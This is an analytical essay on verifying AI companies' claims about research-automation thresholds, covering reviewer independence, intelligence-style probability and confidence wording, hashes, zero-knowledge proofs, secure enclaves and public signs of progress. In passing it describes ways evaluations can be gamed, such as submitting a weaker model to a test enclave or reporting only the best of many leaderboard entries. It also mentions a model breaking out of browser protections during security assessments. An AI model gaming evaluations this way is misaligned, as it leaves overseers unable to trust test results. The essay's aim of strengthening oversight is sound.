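An endorsement is informative only if the reviewer would have challenged a false finding. That requires access to the evidence that would expose the error, the competence to understand it, enough independence to be willing to object, and the freedom to dissent in public.

If each condition held 90% of the time, independently of the others, the reviewer would publicly challenge about 66% of false findings. If freedom to dissent fell to 20%, that figure would drop to about 15%, and perfect access would raise it only to 16%. A company that keeps a veto over the reviewer's dissent would therefore improve the review more by giving up the veto than by sharing more documents.

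**Access.** In February, METR depended on the documents and answers that Anthropic chose to provide. METR had conceded of an earlier review that its methods would not withstand a developer trying to game them. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four levels of assurance in *Frontier AI Auditing*. An auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level. They think the top two levels are not yet feasible. METR's autumn assessment went much deeper than its February review, but Lorica notes that METR still lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

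Access also includes how much time reviewers get. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that Apollo Research and Britain's AI Security Institute each had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. A developer that gives one reviewer generous access also doesn't have to admit another. In *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, Ruberry (2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British institute for testing.

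**Competence.** The Ruina panel knew a great deal about physics and instruments, but intelligence analysts were more likely to have the knowledge needed to judge whether Israel or South Africa had prepared a test. Similarly, METR is well placed to find faults in a survey about AI research, but it said it lacked the expertise in biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, among other fields, to investigate whether AI research is an early proxy for them. A reviewer who states such a limit makes the rest of the review more believable, because readers know which claims the endorsement covers.

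The number of reviewers also matters. METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to its autumn assessment, according to Bot Mutiny.

**Independence.** METR took no payment from Anthropic for that assessment, though it accepted free use of the company's models, mostly for data analysis. Critics worry more about personal ties. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

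The point about authority is right. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded assessors to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank cannot remove its supervisors, whereas Anthropic can remove its assessors. The charge that METR is too close to Anthropic to criticise it is weaker. METR criticised the February evidence and later took a view on the early warning threshold that was also unwelcome to the company. Still, if social ties kept METR from making other criticisms, outsiders would not know.

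Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors disclose their financial relationships, that standard terms prevent companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, and that people wait before moving between auditing and the industry. Reviewers can be independent even when an interested party appoints them. The government appoints special advocates, for example, but their job is to argue against it before a judge who can rule for their side. The Ruina panel had eminent members, but no one appointed to argue against the government in this way.

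**Freedom to dissent.** The intelligence analysts in the Vela case had access and expertise, but they could not publish. Special advocates can object in a closed hearing, which may change the judge's decision but does not inform the public. GovAI's escalation procedure could also leave the public uninformed if an assessor's concerns reached only a company's board.

A reviewer can keep some of this freedom even when almost all the evidence has to stay secret. The agreement could guarantee the reviewer's right to publish one of three verdicts on the finding on a set date: agree, disagree, or unable to tell. Such a short verdict reveals no training methods or satellite data. If none appeared by that date, readers would know that someone had broken the agreement.

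## Stating confidence as intelligence agencies do

A reviewer who agrees that a company's models have not crossed a threshold may be almost certain or only just persuaded, and the agreement alone does not show which. Intelligence agencies have the same problem when they publish a conclusion without its sources, so they report probability and confidence separately. They express how probable a judgement is in standard words such as "likely" (estimative language), and they rate how well the evidence supports it as low, moderate or high (analytic confidence).

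Suppose two analysts each put the chance that a model has crossed a research automation threshold at 50%. One has spent weeks studying the company's records and found the evidence evenly balanced. The other knows almost nothing about the company and chose 50% as a default. A day's reading could easily change the second analyst's estimate but would hardly affect the first's.

### From "serious possibility" to standard words

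In March 1951 American intelligence agencies judged that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". A State Department official asked Sherman Kent, who had worked on the estimate, what odds the phrase meant. Kent recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that he answered about 65%, which startled the official, who had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked his colleagues on the board, who had all agreed to the wording, and the odds they had in mind ranged from 20% to 80%.

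Kent and a colleague drew up a chart of five levels of probability, from "almost certain" (93%, give or take about 6) down to "almost certainly not" (7%, give or take about 5). Some colleagues, whom he called the poets, thought this gave language a false precision. He gave up trying to have the chart printed in every estimate.

American intelligence agencies must now use standard words to express likelihood. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies, lists these words in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015). The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) contains a similar scale, the probability yardstick.

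| American terms | American range | British term | Approximate British range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | Above 0 to 5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% | Likely, probable | 55–75% |
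| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95% to just under 100% |

The two scales are close enough to cause confusion. An American analyst would call a 42% chance "unlikely", while a British analyst would call it a "realistic possibility", which sounds much more worrying.

Both countries distinguish confidence from probability. American analysts may base their confidence on their logic, the quantity and quality of their sources, and how well they understand the topic. They must not put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. British analysts consider the information, the rigour of the analysis, and how complex or changeable the situation is. They also explain where the remaining doubt comes from and, where appropriate, how to reduce it.

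ODNI also asks analysts to name developments that would change a major judgement, and to explain how that judgement differs from what they published before. Both requirements would suit AI companies, which issue findings on one model after another.

### How readers interpret the words

The largest test of such words comes from climate science. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses "very likely" for probabilities above 90% and "very unlikely" for probabilities below 10%. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarised a survey of 25 public samples in 17 languages, with almost 11,000 valid responses. Participants read eight sentences from IPCC reports and estimated the probability each was meant to convey. In every sample, they gave figures closer to 50% than the scientists intended. Fordham University, where Budescu works, reported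 that most people took "very likely" to mean around 70%. Mother Jones' *It Is "Very Likely" That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (2014) put the average reading of "very unlikely" at 41%.

The study also tested whether stating the numerical range beside the word helps. Some participants could consult the IPCC's translation table, while others saw the range each time, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". Including the range roughly doubled the share of answers that matched the IPCC's meaning for the two extreme terms, from 16% to 32% for "very unlikely" and from 19% to 37% for "very likely". Even so, about two-thirds of answers fell outside the stated range.

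Psychologists found that figures had a similar benefit in an intelligence forecast. They showed about 1,200 adults in Canada and the United States a table of NATO's probability terms, in which "likely" means 60–90% and "unlikely" means 10–40%. Participants then read a forecast about whether half of 1,000 displaced civilians would survive. Among people who had seen the full table, 40% of those given only the word chose a best estimate within NATO's range, compared with 69% of those given figures, with or without the word. With words alone, the typical answers for "likely" and "unlikely" were both close to 50%. Some people probably chose 50% because they did not know what to say, but figures still helped after the researchers excluded them.

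A glossary at the back of a risk report is therefore a poor substitute for giving the probability range in the sentence itself. Budescu also recommends changing the standard range for each term to match how people ordinarily use it, and letting experts give a narrower range when their evidence supports it.

Whether figures make a forecaster more credible than words depends on the forecast and its outcome. Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, found that figures helped forecasters who gave a low probability and turned out to be wrong, while words did better when a low-probability forecast turned out to be right. The format made no difference for high-probability forecasts. The study also found that words conveyed an implied recommendation more clearly than a probability, while figures did the opposite. A reader told that a risk is "low"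 may therefore mainly understand that there is no need to act.

This may be part of why words appeal to people who want to persuade. *Numbers Tell, Words Sell* (Thaler, Toma and Wang, 2024) reports two experiments. In one, people described the probability of abstract events to others online. In the other, academics described research results to government policymakers. People used words strategically when they had an incentive to push their audience in one direction. A company that wants to reassure the public has the same incentive, so "low" on its own deserves less trust than a numerical range.

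### What a confidence rating leaves out

The confidence scale is harder to interpret because "moderate" has no numerical range. Friedman and Zeckhauser argue in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* that the rating mixes three separate things: how reliable the available evidence is, how far reasonable people could differ about the probability, and how much that probability would be likely to change with further study.

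The search for Osama bin Laden shows why the last two matter. In 2011 the head of the CIA's bin Laden team was 95% sure that bin Laden was in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, while the agency's deputy director, Michael Morell, was 60% sure. Morell told President Obama that he was wary of circumstantial evidence because of the agency's mistakes over Iraq. By then officials had run out of practical ways to learn more, and the people in the compound might leave. Waiting would probably not have settled the disagreement, and Obama ordered the raid.

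Friedman and Zeckhauser tested whether officials notice these distinctions. In 2016 they gave 223 national security professionals at the National War College three scenarios: a hostage rescue, a drone strike and a restriction on air travel. Each scenario included a probability, which varied by 15 percentage points between participants, and a short statement on each of the three parts of confidence. Every part affected at least some of the participants' judgements about what to do.

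Participants rated their willingness to delay on a scale from 1 to 7. When analysts said more study could change their view, participants wanted to wait whether the analysts disagreed (an average of 5.32) or not (5.19). When more study was unlikely to help, the average fell to 4.31 if the analysts largely agreed but only to 5.01 if they did not, a difference that a single confidence rating would have hidden.

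In a second experiment, 1,000 people recruited online made political forecasts and rated their confidence in each of the three ways on a five-point scale. They gave all three the same score only 17% of the time. The three ratings could easily differ for AI research. A company might have excellent records of how fast its research is progressing, while assessors disagree about what the records mean and a new model due in a month will settle the matter.

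American intelligence agencies have themselves had trouble with confidence ratings. In a critique written in 2019 and released five years later, the National Intelligence University (2024) complained that ODNI's directive had not defined confidence levels, that agencies used different criteria, and that most reports seemed to default to "moderate". It also gave an example it considered nonsensical, in which analysts are almost certain that one country will invade another but have low confidence in that judgement.

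That combination can make sense, however. In 2007 the CIA's director, Michael Hayden, told President Bush that a reactor at al-Kibar in Syria was surely part of a weapons programme. But he gave the judgement with low confidence because the agency could not find the rest of the programme, such as a plant for extracting plutonium. The analysts' near-certainty came mostly from what they already believed about Syria. Similarly, an AI company that has long expected its models to automate research could be very sure, on thin evidence, that they had crossed a threshold. By stating low confidence, it would warn readers that the evidence was thin.

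### The origin of COVID-19

American assessments of COVID-19's origin show how badly people outside the intelligence agencies can misunderstand this language. In August 2021 ODNI published a summary of a review that President Biden had ordered. Four agencies and the National Intelligence Council, which coordinates joint assessments, thought with low confidence that people had probably caught the virus naturally from an animal. The FBI favoured a laboratory accident with moderate confidence, and three other agencies could not decide. All of them considered both explanations plausible.

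The Energy Department, which runs national laboratories with biological expertise, moved to the laboratory explanation in 2023, and the CIA followed in January 2025. The agencies' known positions then looked like this:

| Agencies | More likely origin | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| National Intelligence Council and four agencies | Natural exposure | Low |
| FBI | Laboratory accident | Moderate |
| Energy Department | Laboratory accident | Low |
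| CIA | Research-related | Low |
| One other agency | Undecided | None given |

People often counted the agencies' conclusions as votes, which makes small differences look large. If one agency puts the chance of a laboratory accident at 55% and another puts it at 45%, they almost agree but are counted on opposite sides. The count also leaves out differences in expertise and reasoning. The FBI and the Energy Department reached the same conclusion for different reasons, so neither was simply confirming the other's case.

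People often left out the confidence ratings when they repeated the conclusions. The Wall Street Journal article that revealed the Energy Department's change of view reported the department's low confidence, but its headline did not. Two days later the FBI's director, Christopher Wray, said on television that the pandemic had most likely begun with a laboratory incident, but did not mention that the bureau had moderate confidence in that conclusion. In April 2025 the White House replaced a government website on COVID-19 with a page that called a lab leak the virus's true origin.

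ODNI's rule against putting confidence and likelihood in one sentence prevents readers from confusing the two, but it may also make it easier for a politician to quote a conclusion without its confidence rating. The CIA's January 2025 statement on the origin of COVID-19 put both in one sentence, and said the agency still found a natural origin plausible. That wording doesn't fit the rule well, but it was harder to quote misleadingly.

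The 2021 summary named evidence that could settle the question, such as proof that a laboratory in Wuhan had been handling the virus or a close ancestor before the outbreak. This was perhaps its most useful part. When the CIA changed its view, officials said it had reconsidered existing evidence and had not received new intelligence, so readers of the summary could tell that nobody had found the evidence it named.

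A declaration on research automation should express its doubt in a way that makes the conclusion hard to quote without it. "We think it slightly more likely than not, on thin evidence" is less elegant than a confidence level, but a headline writer would have trouble presenting it as fact.

### The words AI companies use

Anthropic states many of its risk judgements in words such as "very low" and "low". On June 25, 2026, it changed the alignment risk rating in the executive summary of the Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 system card from "low" to "very low", to match the detailed section. For about two weeks before the correction, anyone who read only the summary had the wrong rating and could not have known that from the word "low" alone.

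The difference between "low" and "very low", which had been a slip in June, marked a real change by September. In that month's system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents involving its models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests. If the company had given ranges, readers could have seen how much the estimated risk had risen.

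The September explanation also shows how confidence can affect probability. Suppose a company is 90% sure of its safety analysis, which puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 10,000, but thinks the chance is 1 in 100 if the analysis is wrong. The overall chance is then about 1 in 900. If new incidents reduce the company's trust in the analysis to 70%, the overall chance rises to about 1 in 330, even though nobody has shown that the analysis is wrong. When the estimated risk is very small, most of the danger can come from the possibility that the assessors are mistaken.

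Readers also need to know what "low" describes. Anthropic's launch announcement for the June models called their level of misaligned behaviour low, which was a test result and not a rating of catastrophic risk. A low risk from automated research is also different from a low chance that a model has crossed the research automation threshold. A company could think its model has quite likely crossed the threshold and still rate the risk as low because it trusts its safeguards.

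The intelligence scale would only partly solve this problem. The lowest American band runs from 1% to 5%, and most people would not call a 1% chance of catastrophe "very low". The bands work for judging whether a model has crossed a threshold, but for the risk of catastrophe, a company would need finer divisions below 1%, or plain figures.

### What "cannot rule out" means

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, then an unreleased model, had reached the Critical level for hacking. That level requires, for example, the ability to find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explained that preliminary tests had shown significant advances. The company tightened security and paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the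 new requirements.

"Cannot rule out" means that the evidence has not pushed the probability that a model has a capability below whatever level the speaker considers negligible. On its own, the phrase is compatible with a 3% chance or a 90% chance, so it does not mean that the model probably has the capability. It may also reflect weak tests as much as a strong model, since a company that had run no tests could truthfully say it about any capability.

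Kent wanted analysts to give the odds of an event when they could estimate them, and to reserve the word "possible" for important events whose odds they could not estimate. He pointed out that any horse in a ten-horse race, even one with three legs, could possibly win.

The phrase "cannot rule out" is a better reason to take precautions than to believe that a model has crossed a threshold. Suppose the harm from leaving a dangerous model unprotected would be 50 times the burden of protecting it. Precautions are then worth taking if the probability that the model is dangerous is above 2%. A company can reasonably tighten security because it cannot rule out a crossing, and a listener can approve while still thinking that a crossing is unlikely.

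Besides the phrase itself, OpenAI's announcement mentioned strong test results and described costly steps. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that the company now believed Astra met the Critical threshold. The model had scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because it might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 recent flaws in V8, which runs JavaScript in Chrome. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unreported flaws. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a browser's protections and gained full control of a hardened operating system.

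"Cannot rule out" still does not imply yes. In August OpenAI could have given a rough probability, said that its confidence was low because testing had only just begun, and named the tests that would settle the matter. Readers could then have judged the September finding against a more definite estimate. METR's view that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold is similarly imprecise, since "plausibly" could cover a wide range of probabilities.

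### A specimen finding

The example below combines the two scales with the three parts of confidence that Friedman and Zeckhauser distinguish. It comes from an imaginary government agency that has to protect some of its sources.

> *The agencies, company and figures in this example are fictional.* The Office of Computing Assessment judges it likely (60–75%) that Corvane AI has crossed the research automation threshold we published in March. Crossing it means the company's models can do all the work of at least one of its research teams at a similar cost. We have moderate confidence in this judgement. We tested Corvane's newest model ourselves, examined the company's computing and staffing records, and interviewed 22 of its researchers. We also used classified reporting, but would have reached the same judgement without it. Our tests are the strongest evidence. Their main weakness is that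 the longest task took three days, whereas the team's projects usually last months. Our analysts' individual estimates ranged from 50% to 85%. The Defence Science Bureau disagrees with us and thinks a crossing unlikely (25–40%), because people at Corvane still choose which experiments to run. In June Corvane will finish a three-month project that its model is running alone. We would raise our estimate above 90% if independent researchers could reproduce the main results, and lower it below 40% if staff had to rescue the project. We do not expect to learn much more before then. This is our second finding of this kind, and we do not yet have a record of accuracy.

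### Borrowed authority

The last sentence of the specimen responds to a serious objection. Readers associate phrases such as "moderate confidence" with a profession that has decades of practice, so a company that adopts them may appear to have measured its uncertainty when it has only guessed. To judge the company's 70% estimates, readers would need to know how often the things it called 70% likely turned out to be true. If about 70% of them did, its forecasts are well calibrated. AI companies do not yet have such a record.

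Even experienced officials can be badly calibrated. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) reports surveys in which 1,894 national security officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners made over 60,000 estimates. When they gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true less than 60% of the time. Statements they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. Using words instead of figures made no meaningful difference.

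Those were quick survey answers, and formal intelligence work has a mixed record. The same article describes a study of 1,514 Canadian intelligence forecasts that were too cautious, and another of 199 American judgements on nuclear proliferation that were overconfident at first but improved. Readers therefore can't apply a standard discount to an AI company's stated probability, because they don't know whether the company is overconfident or too cautious.

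The best reply is that a company can't start building a track record until it states probabilities. Nobody can score "low" or "cannot rule out", so a company that uses only such words could publish findings for twenty years without anyone learning how reliable they are. Stated probabilities let people count the mistakes. Officials can also learn to make fewer of them, since two minutes of training significantly reduced their overconfidence in the surveys.

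Outsiders can detect gross overconfidence from a fairly short record. Suppose a company makes ten separate claims, each with 90% probability, and outsiders later learn which were true. If the company is well calibrated, the chance that four or more are false is about 1%. If its claims are true only 57% of the time, that chance is about 69%. Detecting subtler errors would take many more claims, and claims about the same model might all fail together. Companies could build a record faster by also publishing smaller forecasts, such as what their next model will score on a private test or whether it will finish a particular project without help.

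The objection applies more to the confidence rating than to the probability. Outsiders can eventually score a probability, but they cannot check whether "moderate" was the right rating, and intelligence agencies themselves disagree on what it means. A new declarer would do better to give a probability range and describe the weaknesses in its evidence, adding a rating only if it has published a definition of it.

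## Checking a claim without seeing its evidence

A company that puts a probability on its finding still asks readers to trust evidence they cannot see. Outsiders can use cryptography and secure hardware to check parts of a claim while the evidence stays secret. They can also use public signs to roughly check some of the rest.

### Sealing the evidence with a hash

A hash function is a public procedure that turns a file of any length into a short code, called a hash. Changing one comma in the file produces a completely different hash. Nobody knows a practical way to work back from a modern hash to the file, or to make a second file with the same hash. A company could use one to commit itself to its evidence:

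1. It writes a file containing the evidence, such as test scores, survey answers and its estimate of the pace of research.
2. It adds a long random string to the file.
3. It computes the hash and publishes it on the day of the declaration.
4. Months or years later, it publishes the file or shows it to a reviewer.
5. The reader computes the file's hash and compares it with the published one. If they match, nobody has changed the file.

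The random string prevents anyone from guessing the file's contents. Suppose the file held only the company's estimate of its speed-up, between 1.00 and 3.00 to two decimal places. Without the string, a competitor could hash all 201 possible files and see which one matched.

Anthropic used hashes in April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws. More than 99% of the flaws it had found were still unfixed, so describing them would have helped attackers. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) published 15 hashes of flaw reports and working attacks, including attacks on web browsers and a smartphone lock screen. They promised to release each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the software's maintainers.

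The hashes show that Anthropic had certain files in April, and anyone can use them to detect later changes. They don't show that the files describe real flaws, and according to a footnote, the files "could be empty".

Anthropic later extended the practice to a public ledger, which listed 7,349 hashes by November 2 (Anthropic, 2026). A matching hash is little evidence that a file's contents are correct. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) examined flaws whose severity both Claude and the software's maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them critical or high, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. A reader could confirm that nobody had altered Claude's ratings and still conclude that many were too high.

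A hash can prove a file's existence only from the day someone outside the company that holds the file first saw the hash. The ledger's "date committed" comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day Anthropic computed or first listed the hash. Garrity, who works for the security company VulnCheck, found that Anthropic had updated the ledger only twice in its first few months, both times in bulk.

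A company could also cheat by publishing two hashes, one for a file concluding that its models have crossed a threshold and one for a file concluding that they have not, then later revealing whichever file looks better. To prevent this, a company can publish one labelled hash for each finding and never delete any. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the company keeps every hash on its ledger, even for findings it withdraws. But if it withdraws a finding before revealing it, outsiders see only the hash and the date, so they cannot tell what the finding was.

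For research automation, hashes would be most useful to people who see the evidence at different times. If a parliamentary committee obtained a confidential copy of a report that METR had reviewed, it could use the hash to check that the text was the same. Hashes could also protect raw data. If Anthropic had published a hash of its 16 survey answers before asking five staff what they had meant, a reviewer could have confirmed the original answers. But if nobody ever opens the file, the public learns only that some file exists, and a government might keep a classified file closed for decades.

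### Proving that a secret passes a test

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a secret passes a public check without revealing the secret. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) gives a toy example in which a public program adds two secret numbers and gets 5. Anyone can verify that the prover ran the program on two numbers that add to 5, but nobody can tell whether they were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4. The prover's software expresses each step of the program as a mathematical relationship, so faking a step would make the proof fail.

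Google published a proof of this kind in March 2026. Its researchers had found a more efficient way for a future quantum computer to break the elliptic curve cryptography that protects Bitcoin and other systems. They estimated that the attack would need fewer than 500,000 physical qubits (the basic units of a quantum computer), about a twentieth of the previous estimate. Publishing the circuit, the list of operations the computer would carry out, might help attackers. Babbush and Neven explained in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* (2026) that unsupported estimates could also do harm by spreading fear about cryptocurrencies. Google therefore kept the circuit secret and published a proof that it existed.

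*Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes a public program that Google wrote to test a secret circuit. The program ran the circuit on about 9,000 random inputs, checked the answers and measured the circuit's size. Google also published the circuit's hash. The program generated the test inputs from the circuit itself, so Google could not simply pick easy ones. A circuit that failed on one input in every thousand would have had about a 1 in 8,000 chance of passing.

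The proof showed only that Google had a circuit of a certain size for one step of the attack, the step that requires most of the computation. It did not establish Google's estimate that a quantum computer could break a key in about nine minutes. That estimate also depended on assumptions about hardware that nobody has built, such as its error rate and how fast its control system reacts.

The public program also had bugs. Two weeks later Trail of Bits, a security company, forged a proof that passed Google's verification and appeared to beat Google's results. One bug let a malformed instruction run without the program counting it. The forged proof showed none of the most resource-intensive operations, although the circuit behind it used almost six million. Google fixed the bugs, and its scientific claim stood. Trail of Bits concluded that zero-knowledge proofs still require trust, but in software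 and cryptographers instead of scientific experts. The company could find the bugs only because Google had published the program, which is another reason to keep a test public when the evidence is secret.

About two months after Google announced its secret circuits, André Schrottenloher, a researcher in France, published circuits with similar resource requirements in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (2026). Gidney, who helped write the Google paper, wrote in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (2026) that the key ideas were already in the team's earlier papers. Gidney now thinks the team should have published its circuits. Announcing a secret solution attracts people to the problem, and knowing that a solution exists can make it easier to find. An AI company that proved it had a secret method for doubling its efficiency would encourage its competitors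 in the same way.

### Why research automation is harder to prove

Claims about a quantum circuit are convenient to prove because a program can run the circuit and check whether it works. No program can determine whether an AI model could replace a company's researchers, so someone would first have to turn the researchers' work into a list of tasks with a pass mark. The proof would then show only that the model passed those tasks, and people could still dispute whether the tasks represented the researchers' job.

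A company could prove a narrower claim, such as that a model with a particular hash fixed 32 of 41 secret bugs, as judged by a public grading program. Even that would take a lot of computing power, because the prover has to account for every step of the computation, and a large model performs an enormous number of steps to write a single sentence.

To support a claim about the pace of research, a company could prove that a public formula, applied to its secret scores, gives a speed-up of 1.9. This would confirm the arithmetic, but it wouldn't show that the scores were genuine, since the proof would be just as valid if they were invented. It also wouldn't show that the formula was the right one, which matters because METR's estimate for Anthropic varied widely with the method. The calculation would also depend on an assumption about how fast the company would have progressed without AI.

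### Testing a hidden model

Secure evaluation is a more direct approach, in which an outsider's test runs on the company's model without the outsider getting the model's weights or the company seeing the questions. The test runs in an enclave, a protected area of a computer whose chips encrypt everything in memory so that even the computer's owner can't read it. Each side first gets a signed hash of the enclave's software and checks that it matches the software they agreed on. Both sides then send their material to the enclave in encrypted form. After the test, the agreed results leave the enclave and the operator shuts it down.

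*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes a 2024 trial in which the nonprofit OpenMined tested this approach with Anthropic and Britain's AI Safety Institute. The trial used GPT-2, an old model that anyone can download, and five rows of a public dataset, so it did not protect any secrets.

In August 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced the first trial of this method with real secrets, in which outsiders tested Google DeepMind's proprietary model Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. AVERI, a research institute that works on AI auditing, tested it with unused questions from the benchmark organisation MLCommons, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested it with its own private questions about harmful content. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that the testers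 could not see the model's weights and that Google DeepMind could not see the questions or the model's responses.

The testers still had to trust Google more than the design intended. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026) says an enclave is safe as long as the cloud provider and the chip maker do not collude. In this pilot, Google owned the model, ran the cloud and provided the service that verified the enclave's signed hash. The design lets a company hide some code from the tester if that code uses only approved functions that cannot send data out. Google's model relied on proprietary functions that would have been too hard to replace, so AVERI could not inspect all the code. Google told AVERI about this, and AVERI accepted it.

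Secure evaluation also doesn't show that the model in the enclave is the one the company uses. A company that wanted a finding of "not crossed" could submit a weaker version. Companies could make such a substitution harder by publishing a hash of the tested weights and having their other servers produce signed hashes of the weights they run. But identical weights can perform very differently with other instructions, better tools or more computing time. For research automation, the version that matters is the one the company's researchers use, with access to its code and chips. An embedded assessor could identify that version, which an enclave cannot do alone.

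The 2026 pilot also fell far short of testing research ability, since it only put questions to a small model on a single chip. Testing whether a model can do a researcher's job would mean giving a much larger model tools and chips for days or weeks, inside an enclave built to restrict what gets out. Trask and colleagues say the next step is to spread enclaves across many chips. They put the computing overhead at under 5% and found that legal agreements and code review were the main obstacle. Testers who want to examine a model's internal workings will have to wait longer, since *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* judges the hardware ready for use but says the tools for this still have to be built and tested. Casper and Mindermann (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, likewise describe a gap between what is possible and what anyone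 has put into practice.

### Signs in public

Outsiders can also look for effects of automated research that a company cannot easily hide. METR did something similar when it relied on months of public use to judge Opus 4.6. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests that governments could detect secret AI research under an international ban by looking at hiring, chip rentals and unexplained gains in what models can do. The same clues could support or undercut a declaration, but all of them can produce both false positives and false negatives.

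| Public sign | Why it might appear without a crossing | Why it might be missing after a crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Faster releases | The company splits one improvement into several releases | The company keeps its best models for itself |
| Less hiring of researchers | The company is short of money | Each researcher achieves more with AI, so the company wants more of them |
| Bigger compute purchases | The company needs chips to serve customers | The AI finds better methods that need few chips |
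| Rising scores on independent tests | The model has seen the questions | The tests are saturated, or outsiders can test only older models |

Release dates can mislead people about AI progress. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April but did not plan to make it generally available, so someone counting public releases would have missed a large improvement. If Anthropic had not announced the model, outsiders would have had little chance of noticing the improvement.

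Compute purchases are a poor guide to some kinds of research. According to an analysis Scher cites, developers made about half of the technical advances behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing power than eight high-end chips provide. Other ideas work in small experiments but fail in large ones, so researchers need many chips to test them. A company might therefore buy more chips because its AI was producing lots of promising ideas, but it might also buy them because its chatbot had become popular.

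A company can influence even independent test scores by choosing what to submit. Trask and colleagues cite a study in which one leading developer tested 27 private versions of its models on a public leaderboard and published the best result. Suppose all 27 versions were equally good and each score had a typical random error of 10 points. On average, the best score would be about 20 points too high. Secure evaluation would keep the questions secret, but a company could still enter many versions and report only the best score unless the tester published every result.

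A sign is only useful if it is clearly more likely when the threshold has been crossed than when it hasn't. If hiring slows after 50% of crossings and 40% of the time without one, a slowdown should raise a listener's confidence in the claim from 50% to only about 56%. Several signs together can also be weaker evidence than they look, because they may share another cause. For example, a surge of investment could pay for both more chips and more frequent releases without AI doing any more of the research.

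Signs are more useful when a declaration implies something specific about them. If a company declares that automation has doubled its pace, its models should improve noticeably faster over the following year. If the released models keep improving at the old rate, the company might say it is holding back better ones. It could support this by letting an outsider test a withheld model in an enclave, without releasing it.

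## How publics and legislatures have received such declarations

Declarations about research automation are too new to have much of a record with the public or legislatures, but there is a record for older declarations that relied on withheld evidence. In the closest precedent, which also involved a numerical threshold, American officials in the 1980s accused the Soviet Union of testing nuclear weapons larger than a treaty allowed.

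### Soviet tests and the 150-kiloton limit

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in 1974. It limited underground nuclear tests to an explosive yield of 150 kilotons of TNT. By March 1987 the US Senate had not approved the treaty, but both governments considered themselves bound by it. That month the Reagan administration told Congress that a number of Soviet tests were a "likely violation".

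American scientists could not measure these explosions on the spot, so they estimated the yields from seismic waves, the vibrations that an explosion sends through the earth. According to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study by an agency that advised Congress, an estimate took three steps:

1. Analysts measured the size of a particular wave on a seismometer's recording.
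2. They corrected it for distance and for conditions at the recording station, which gave the explosion's seismic magnitude.
3. They converted the magnitude into a yield, using a formula based on explosions of known size.

The third step caused most of the trouble. The known explosions were American and French, and scientists had calibrated the formula for the Nevada test site. The same bomb produces bigger waves at the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan, because the cold, solid rock there transmits an explosion's energy strongly, while the unusually hot rock deep beneath Nevada absorbs much of it.

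Suppose magnitude rises by 0.75 whenever the yield rises tenfold, and the Kazakh rock adds 0.3 to every reading. An analyst who used the Nevada formula without a correction would overestimate each Soviet yield by a factor of 10^(0.3/0.75), or about 2.5. A 60-kiloton test would appear to be at the 150-kiloton limit, and a legal 150-kiloton test would appear to be 377 kilotons. Much of the dispute was about how large the correction should be.

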